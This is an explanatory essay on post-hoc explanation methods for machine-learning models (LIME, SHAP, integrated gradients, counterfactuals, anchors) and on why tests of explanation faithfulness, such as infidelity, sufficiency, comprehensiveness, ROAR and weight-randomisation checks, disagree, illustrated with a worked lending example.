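# Why explaining black-box machine-learning models is hard: faithfulness, stability and understanding in post-hoc explanation

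## What a post-hoc explanation is and how the common methods produce one

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to past examples. It turns a set of inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. A lender's model, for instance, may take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a score that the lender uses to decide whether to grant the loan.

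People can read some models directly, such as a short decision tree, but even a small neural network can be too complex to follow. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small network trained to predict law students' grades from three features, which had 941 weights. A black-box model is one whose workings its users cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because they can see only its inputs and outputs, as when a supplier keeps the details secret.

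A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate procedure, or sometimes the model itself, produces afterwards. It leaves the model as it is. (The alternative is to build an interpretable model from the start, one that people can read without help.)

A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as why a particular applicant got a particular score. A global explanation covers the whole model. The two can differ because a feature that matters greatly across all applicants may play no part in a particular case. Most methods used in practice are local. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed people at about thirty organisations and found nobody who had deployed a global method, though some had studied them in research.

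A very simple model makes it easy to check what each local method computes. Suppose a lender's model uses two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady income, and whether the applicant is free of arrears (overdue payments). The score is 1, meaning approval, if both are true and 0 otherwise. The applicant in this example meets both conditions, so the lender approves the loan.

### Attributions from altered inputs

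A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, meant to say how much each contributed to the output. One way to get such a list is to alter the input and watch what the model does. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", works like this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to need nothing from the model except answers to queries. The steps are:

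1. Describe the input by parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and create many variants by removing some of the parts at random.
2. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight drops.
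4. Fit a linear model to the results, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible and keeping only a handful of features. The coefficients are the explanation.

The lending model has only four possible variants, so there is no need to sample. The original scores 1 and the other three score 0. Suppose that each change to the input halves the weight. The original then has weight 1, the two variants with one change have weight 1/2, and the variant with both changes has weight 1/4. The best-fitting linear model is:

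score ≈ −4/9 + 2/3 × (steady income) + 2/3 × (no arrears)

Each feature therefore gets 2/3. The linear model returns 8/9 for the applicant, where the lender's model returns 1, and −4/9 for somebody with neither advantage, which is not a possible score. A sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a rule that requires both advantages. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and showing the user the result. The choice of parts also limits the method. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no list of patches can show.

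SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") also alters the input, but it assigns each feature a share of the output using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the members and the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output as the winnings.

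The calculation requires defining the model's score when only some of the features are known. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so the software fills the gaps from background data, a set of reference cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For a set S of known features, the software takes each row of background data, replaces its values for the features in S with the applicant's, and runs the model on the result. The average score over these rows is v(S). Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages only over cases that match the applicant on S, which reduces to the simpler average if the features are assumed to be independent.

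With d features in all, the attribution to feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials come from averaging over every order in which the applicant's features could be revealed one at a time. The value φᵢ is the average change in the expected score when feature i is revealed.

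Suppose the background data is spread evenly over the lending model's four possible cases. Only one is approved, so the average score before anything is known is 1/4.

| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| Steady income only | 1/2 |
| No arrears only | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

If steady income comes first, it lifts the average from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. If it comes second, it lifts the average from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. Its attribution is the mean of the two gains, 3/8. The same calculation gives 3/8 for the absence of arrears. The starting average plus the two attributions equals the applicant's score: 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.

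Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy, and they require two more. A missing feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall, which they call consistency. They proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights does not, as the 8/9 above illustrates, though they also found weights under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values. The proof shows that the attributions are unique only for a given v, and different background data would give a different v and so different attributions.

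Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A model with 16 features has 32,768 sets S to consider for each feature, and each set requires an average over the background rows. The general-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use samples. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows, a common choice in the software's tutorials, and at most 1,024 sets of features. Explaining 9,000 cases from one credit dataset still took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

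### Attributions from gradients

Gradients offer a way to explain neural networks with less computation, since the software that trains the networks already computes them. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes very slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's score with respect to the input image, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The result, displayed as an image, is a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would move the score most.

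The weakness of a gradient is that it describes the model's behavior only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a model that has a single feature, x. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

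Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images it may be a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance from baseline to input, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1, equal to the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of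 the network.

The lending rule jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. A smooth stand-in is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for income and one for arrears. Both numbers equal 1 for the applicant, so the gradient is 1 for each feature. Integrated gradients, starting from a baseline where both are 0, give each feature 1/2.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they start from the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the baseline is zero for both numbers and the input is 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values split the output equally, because raising only one of the numbers from zero leaves the output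 at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation gives no scores to features. It is a changed version of the input for which the model's decision would have been different. In the example that Wachter and colleagues use, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. They look for the changed input x′ by minimising:

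λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises the gap between the model's output f(x′) and the desired output y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance measure strongly affects the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues took a network that predicts law students' grades and calculated what would have to change for each student's prediction to be average. When they used ordinary squared distance and forced race to take one of its two permitted values, one student's grade-point average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, which no student could achieve. They then added up the absolute changes instead, dividing each by the feature's typical spread in the data. With this measure, only the same student's entrance-test score had to change, from 18.3 to 34.9. For the two black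 students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

The approved applicant in the lending example has two equally close counterfactuals. Having no steady income would change the result to refusal, and so would having arrears, with everything else the same in each case.

SHAP gives steady income 3/8, yet losing it would lower the applicant's score from 1 to 0. Both statements are correct, and anyone can verify them from the four cases. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, which is 3/4, and splits it equally between the two features. The counterfactual changes just one of the applicant's features, and changing either one leads to refusal. The 3/8 therefore doesn't measure how far the score would fall without a steady income. The drop of 1 can't be each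 feature's contribution either, since the contributions would then add up to 2, twice the score itself.

SHAP and counterfactual explanations also diverge for an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record. SHAP gives each feature −1/8, because together they account for the fall from the average of 1/4 to 0. A reader might infer that each shortcoming does a little harm by itself, but fixing only one would still leave the applicant rejected. The only counterfactual that ends in approval changes both.

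An anchor is an explanation in the form of an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018) because their earlier method, LIME, does not show which other inputs an explanation applies to. If LIME shows that "not" pushes the model towards a positive prediction for a film review containing "not bad", a reader may wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in a review containing "not good". The anchor for the first review is the rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. The rule applies only to reviews that contain both words.

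An anchor's precision is the probability that the model gives the same prediction as for the original input when the rule's conditions hold and everything else varies. Its coverage is the probability that the conditions hold. The basic search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds whichever condition gives the highest estimated precision, until the precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among the rules that reach the threshold, those with greater coverage are better. For a model trained on data from a lending website, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan".

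In the two-feature lending model, with the four cases equally common, the search for the approved applicant's rule starts with the empty rule, which covers every case and has a precision of 1/4. Adding "income is steady" raises precision to 1/2 and cuts coverage to 1/2. Adding "no arrears" raises precision to 1 and cuts coverage to 1/4, and the search stops there. An applicant with a steady income and arrears gets a shorter rule, because arrears alone guarantee refusal, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2.

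### Who uses explanations, and for what

The engineers who build the models use these methods most. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly thirty people about how their organisations used explanations, and about twenty data scientists who did not yet use them. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Engineers mainly wanted to check, before release, whether a model had learned something sensible. The interviews are several years old, but *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still lists debugging and model development as engineers' main purposes, citing earlier research. It also cites a finding that data scientists often trust the tools too much.

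The LIME paper gives an example of using an explanation to debug a text classifier. The model sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before. But LIME's list of influential words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The high accuracy came from quirks of the dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues could see what was wrong and where to start fixing it.

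Audit is a second large use of explanations, especially in finance, where the data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had to present their models to internal risk and legal teams. Explanations help those teams judge whether a model behaves sensibly on particular cases. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 81% of those already using AI used some explainability method. Feature importance stood at 72% and Shapley-based methods at 64%. These figures count firms that use a method anywhere in the business, so they don't show who reads the output. Regulators are also interested in explanations. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats explainability as essential to accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

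Other explanations go to people who act on a prediction or are affected by it. Loan officers and content moderators receive attributions alongside the model's output. Companies told Bhatt and colleagues that they needed explanations to justify underwriting decisions and answer complaints, but few organisations showed explanations directly to those affected. Domain experts often disagreed with what the methods produced, some calculations were too slow to run on demand, and some explanations risked revealing private data. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted everyone subject to an automated decision to receive a counterfactual, so that they could understand the decision, contest it or work towards a better one.

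Researchers also use explanations to learn about the subject a model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network and proposed extracting patterns from networks for use in hand-written rules. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) write that an unreliable explanation may do little damage in exploratory work of this kind, but that the problem is more serious in legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on the explanation.

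Three questions apply to any post-hoc explanation: does it describe the model accurately, does it stay the same when nothing important has changed, and can the person who receives it understand and use it? An engineer who drops a feature because it came top of a list is trusting that the list describes the model. An applicant who gets different reasons on Monday and Tuesday for the same application has grounds to doubt both sets. Even an accurate list that never varies will mislead a loan officer who takes 3/8 to be the amount by which losing a steady income would lower the model's output.

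## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and why the tests of it disagree

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for the given input. Researchers broadly agree on this but differ about what an explanation has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want it to reflect the model's reasoning process. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer only to the model's behaviour. Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with a neural network's reasoning, so they usually change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the explanation. Many such tests exist, and an explanation that does well on one can do badly on another.

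### Plausible explanations, accurate models and the world

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second program, trained on explanations written by people, that generates text to justify the model's output. The program learns to write what readers find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the model did. Language models' explanations of their own answers raise a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

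People's ratings of explanations can't test faithfulness, because if the raters already understood the model, they would not need an explanation. Comparing an explanation with evidence that people have marked doesn't test faithfulness either. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. A model may get the right answer from other passages, and an explanation that correctly identifies those will score poorly against the marks. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the marks as a measure of plausibility and use separate tests for faithfulness.

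An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

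Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the model is accurate. An engineer looking for a fault most needs faithful explanations of the model's wrong predictions. Even an accurate model may not rely on the features that determine the right answer. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022), which presents an open-source package for comparing explanation methods, describes data in which only features A and B determine the answer, but C and D are correlated with them. A model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation naming C and D would then be faithful, but anyone who checked it against A and B would wrongly reject it.

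Scientists often train a model on data about something like the brain or the climate, then explain the model in the hope of learning how the brain or the climate itself works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this last step does not follow, however good the model and the explanation are. Scientists establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes or mechanisms behind the events. For example, a model could forecast storms very well from a barometer reading, and a faithful explanation would show that the forecast depends on the barometer, but barometers do not cause storms.

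Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can supply a hypothesis worth investigating, but they reject the stronger reading, that it shows how the phenomenon actually works. Even the weaker reading requires scientists to bring in something from outside, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a feature reflects a real mechanism or merely happened to be useful in the training data.

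### Forecasting the effect of a change

One way to test a feature attribution is to use it to forecast how the model's output will move when the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure of the average error of such forecasts:

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here f is the model, x is the input, φᵢ is the attribution to feature i, and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input. The sum is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. E is the average over the changes the tester chooses to try. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

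The lending model from the previous section shows how much that decision matters. The approved applicant has a steady income and no arrears, and removing either advantage, or both, lowers the score from 1 to 0. The table gives the infidelity of four attributions, each of which gives both features the same value.

| Attribution to each feature | Take away one advantage at a time | Take away both together | Try all three changes equally often |
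|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 (LIME) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 (integrated gradients) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3/8 (SHAP) | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

A different pair of numbers scores best in each column. No pair could reach zero in the last column, because each number would have to equal 1 and so would their sum. SHAP's 3/8 never scores best because it compares the applicant with the average of all four possible cases, while the changes tested here remove one or both of the applicant's advantages. If the baseline were an applicant with neither advantage, the Shapley values would be 1/2 each.

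Yeh and colleagues proved general results of the same kind. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the feature values, equals occlusion, which gives each feature the drop in output when that feature alone is missing. If the tester removes sets of features, with frequencies taken from the Shapley formula, the best explanation, multiplied in the same way, equals the Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones, but it also means that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best in a comparison.

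A similar bias affects local fidelity, a common score for how well a linear explanation reproduces the model's outputs on inputs near the original. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* points out that the score depends on how the tester samples those inputs. The score also tends to favour LIME, whose coefficients are fitted to do well on this kind of sample. A feature whose small variations barely affect the output may get little weight from LIME, yet have a large SHAP value because the output would be very different at the feature's background value.

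### Keeping or removing the evidence

Some explanations give no numbers and simply pick out part of the input, such as a few words of a text, as the basis for the output. Researchers call such a selection a rationale. They can also make one from a feature attribution by taking the features with the highest values. DeYoung and colleagues test a rationale R in two ways, where s is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

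sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(input without R)

A rationale does well if its sufficiency score is low, meaning the model reaches nearly the same output from the rationale alone, and its comprehensiveness score is high, meaning the model loses confidence when the rationale is missing.

Suppose a model reads a text of three words, a, b and c, and gives the following scores.

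| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 |
| a | 0.9 |
| b | 0.5 |
| b and c | 0.8 |
| a and c | 0.3 |

One explanation offers {a} as the rationale and another offers {b}.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| {b} | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The word a is almost enough by itself, but the model also does well on b and c without it. The word b is not enough by itself, but the model does badly without it. So {a} is the more faithful rationale by sufficiency and {b} by comprehensiveness. The two measures disagree more sharply on the lending model. If the rationale is steady income alone, comprehensiveness is 1, the best score, and sufficiency is also 1, the worst. If the lender instead approved anyone who had either advantage, the same rationale would score 0 on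 both, the best for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that the disagreement can arise even when adding a feature never lowers the model's score, unlike in the three-word model, where adding c to a lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3. They constructed such a model with four features. With all four present the score is 20, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three attributions, taking the top two features of each as its rationale.

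| Attribution to features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, yet it comes last on the other two measures. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone lowers the score most, but with only those two features present, the score is just 1. Each of the three attributions does best on one test, and any two tests rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders.

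DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and described their ranking of models as a "results board" on which no measure takes precedence. Researchers still use both of their measures. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied them to LegalBERT, a language model for legal texts, which they had trained to predict which human-rights violations applicants allege before the European Court of Human Rights. They then retrained it with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. Its classification performance stayed the same, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A version of the penalty that used shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

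This result could mean that SHAP described the retrained models less accurately, or that the retrained models drew on more words, in which case no short rationale could have been sufficient. A sufficiency score depends on both the accuracy of the explanation and how widely the model's evidence is spread across the text, so comparing two models' scores can't separate the two effects.

### Inputs unlike the training data

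Tests that delete features also give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a text with its key words missing or a photograph full of grey holes. If the output changes sharply, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting badly to a strange input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs degraded in the same way, reached 63.53%. The degraded photographs still contained most of the useful information, so the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

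They proposed a test that includes the retraining, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"):

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing pixels at random. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster.

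Hooker and colleagues first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the useless features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12.

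They then ran the test on three collections of photographs. In these 2018 results, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single estimate. But squaring the estimates before averaging them, or taking their variance instead of their mean, did far better than random. The squared version had not been published, although it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code.

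ROAR removes one source of error but introduces others, because its accuracy figures come from retrained networks, not from the network that the explanations describe. If two features carry the same information, the original model may rely entirely on one of them, and a retrained model can switch to the other without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop would show when the last copy of the information had been removed.

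*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that retrained networks can also learn from the shape of the removed pixels. If a method picks out a bird exactly, the missing pixels form the bird's outline, which a new network could learn to recognise, so the more precise explanation might get the worse score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions. These findings weaken the 2018 ranking of methods, but not the demonstration that deletion without retraining can mislead.

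Developers can even exploit the unfamiliar inputs to raise their scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when the model receives a cut text and changes the output only then. On a collection of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's classification score stayed at 58.2. LIME's rationales rose from 0.16 to 0.66, so the random ones scored almost as high, although they were no more informative than before.

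### Models with known contributions

Another way to test explanation methods is to apply them to models whose workings are already known. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) generated 2,000 artificial models. Each was a sum of terms, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, so the contribution of every term to an output was known exactly. Some terms combine two or more features, but methods such as SHAP give one number per feature. They therefore grouped the terms and features that overlapped, and compared the terms' total with the features' total in each group.

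SHAP came closest to the true contributions. All the methods did worse on models with more features and more interactions between them. Some methods often failed to produce an explanation. SHAP produced one for 91% of the models and LIME for 39%, mostly the simpler ones.

The researchers repeated the comparison with models trained on real data, again using only models that were sums of separate terms. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. On home-loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, SHAP's average distance was 0.003 for one type of model and 0.001 for another, while LIME's was 0.949 and 0.193.

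Errors of this kind can hide discrimination. One of the trained networks predicted house prices in the Boston area partly from a figure based on the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP recovered the effect of this feature fairly accurately. LIME captured little more than the average effect, and MAPLE, another method based on local linear models, missed it. An auditor using MAPLE would have seen no sign that the network used race. Carmichael and Scheirer also found that a method's numbers can add up to nearly the right output but still divide it wrongly among the features.

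SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. If a model is purely a sum of one-feature functions, the Shapley formula, with the usual way of filling in missing features, returns each function's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer added the averages back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would have to match the functions' values. SHAP's accuracy, too, declined on models with interactions, which are harder to explain.

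What counts as the true contribution is itself open to choice, even for very simple models. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the coefficient for missed payments is −0.5, an applicant has missed none, and the average applicant has missed two. The contribution of missed payments could be any of the following:

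- −0.5, the coefficient, which shows how the total responds to one more missed payment.
- 0, the coefficient times the applicant's value, which is the amount that the feature adds to this applicant's total.
- +1, the coefficient times the difference from the average, which shows how much the applicant gains over an average applicant.

In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues treated the coefficients of a logistic regression as the true explanation. Plain gradients necessarily had a rank correlation of 1 on the FICO data, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. LIME scored 0.994 and SHAP only 0.384, compared with 0.005 for random numbers. So SHAP was almost perfect on this dataset in one study and mediocre in another. The two teams explained different models, but they also defined a feature's contribution differently.

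Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, treated the coefficient times the applicant's value as each feature's true contribution and compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 datasets. Local permutation importance, which measures how the output changes on average when a feature takes its value from other cases, performed best by rank correlation, while LIME performed best by Euclidean or cosine similarity. On some datasets, the rank correlation of LIME and SHAP with the true contributions was close to zero or negative. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on how researchers measure closeness, even when they know the true contributions.

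OpenXAI also includes a test that adds a little random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. On the FICO data, the change was 0.131 for plain gradients and 0.130 for random rankings. On an income dataset, gradients did worse than random rankings, with a change of 0.297 compared with 0.326.

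The most likely explanation for these figures is that the software orders or disturbs the features differently in the two tests. A difference in definition does not easily explain them. If every feature gets equal noise, disturbing the features with the largest coefficients should change a logistic regression's output most. The gradients and SmoothGrad both ranked the coefficients perfectly, and SmoothGrad scored 0.177 on the FICO data.

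Models with known contributions are most useful for ruling methods out. Carmichael and Scheirer say that their comparison can expose a bad method but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models. A method that succeeds on sums of simple terms may still fail on a large network whose features interact in many ways, which is the kind of model people most need explained.

### Scrambling the model

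The tests so far change the input or start from a known model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the network itself. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until the whole network was random or in one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned. For example, the gradient of the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. An edge detector would fail the test because it draws the same outlines whatever the network has learned.

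In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on data with shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a normally trained network. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation and a related method, guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data, although both had done well on other measures.

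*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, which supports the suspicion that guided backpropagation fails the test because it modifies them. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images and the task. When each image held several objects and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. With an ordinary photograph of one object, a method may have little chance to produce a visibly different map.

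Failing this test is therefore a warning about a method on a particular kind of data. Passing it proves little, because a method that turned the weights into random numbers would also pass by giving a different map for every network.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of why so many reasonable tests disagree. They write each test in a common form:

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

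The symbol ν stands for the choice of comparisons, such as the text without the rationale or the applicant with a different income. For each comparison ω, the rule ℓ measures how well the model's response fits the explanation. A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, the input without the rationale, and ℓ is the drop in score. Infidelity uses many comparisons, and ℓ is the negative squared error of the forecast, so a higher number means a better explanation.

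They rewrote eight published tests in this form and showed that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. ROAR does not fit, because it trains new models instead of querying the existing one. The random-weights test would not fit either, because it also replaces the existing model.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might have different ideas of faithfulness, with some requiring an explanation to match the network's internal computation and others only its outputs. They might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error. Or they might share an idea of faithfulness that is too general to determine what should be measured. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third reason for the eight tests. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but they define different quantities, so better measurement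 would not make them agree.

Whether an explanation is accurate has no definite answer until someone settles what the explanation means. A rationale can mean either that the model needs the highlighted words or that those words alone are enough for its prediction. An attribution can be a forecast of what happens when a feature changes, or only a ranking of features by importance.

On this view, the purpose of an explanation should determine the test. Someone who will read only the highlighted sentences of a long judgment needs to know that those sentences are sufficient. A moderator who wants to know whether deleting a phrase would make a post acceptable needs comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues add that legal rules and the aims behind them can narrow the choice, and they apply this to the notices US lenders send to rejected applicants. The rules and aims justify some of the choices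 in one bank's procedure but leave others open.

Some researchers are less hopeful about the tests. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and two co-authors, which concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite a 2020 study in which Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychology to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity.

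The appeal to purpose answers this criticism only in part. It works for the three-word example, where {a} and {b} are good answers to different questions. But no purpose could justify counting the fall from 76.68% to 0.5% as a loss of information when retrained networks still reached 63.53%, or make a test valid when a trick raises the score of random rationales from 0.05 to 0.65. These are measurement errors, which Shanklin and colleagues treat as separate from the issue they address. They also allow that some choices, such as what to replace a removed feature with, may be partly a matter of purpose and partly of error.

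If the choice of test depends on the explanation's purpose, several tests may be defensible, and a company could choose the one its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen test and the reasons for it, which would let outsiders object. This safeguard would be stronger if the company had to commit to a test before seeing the scores.

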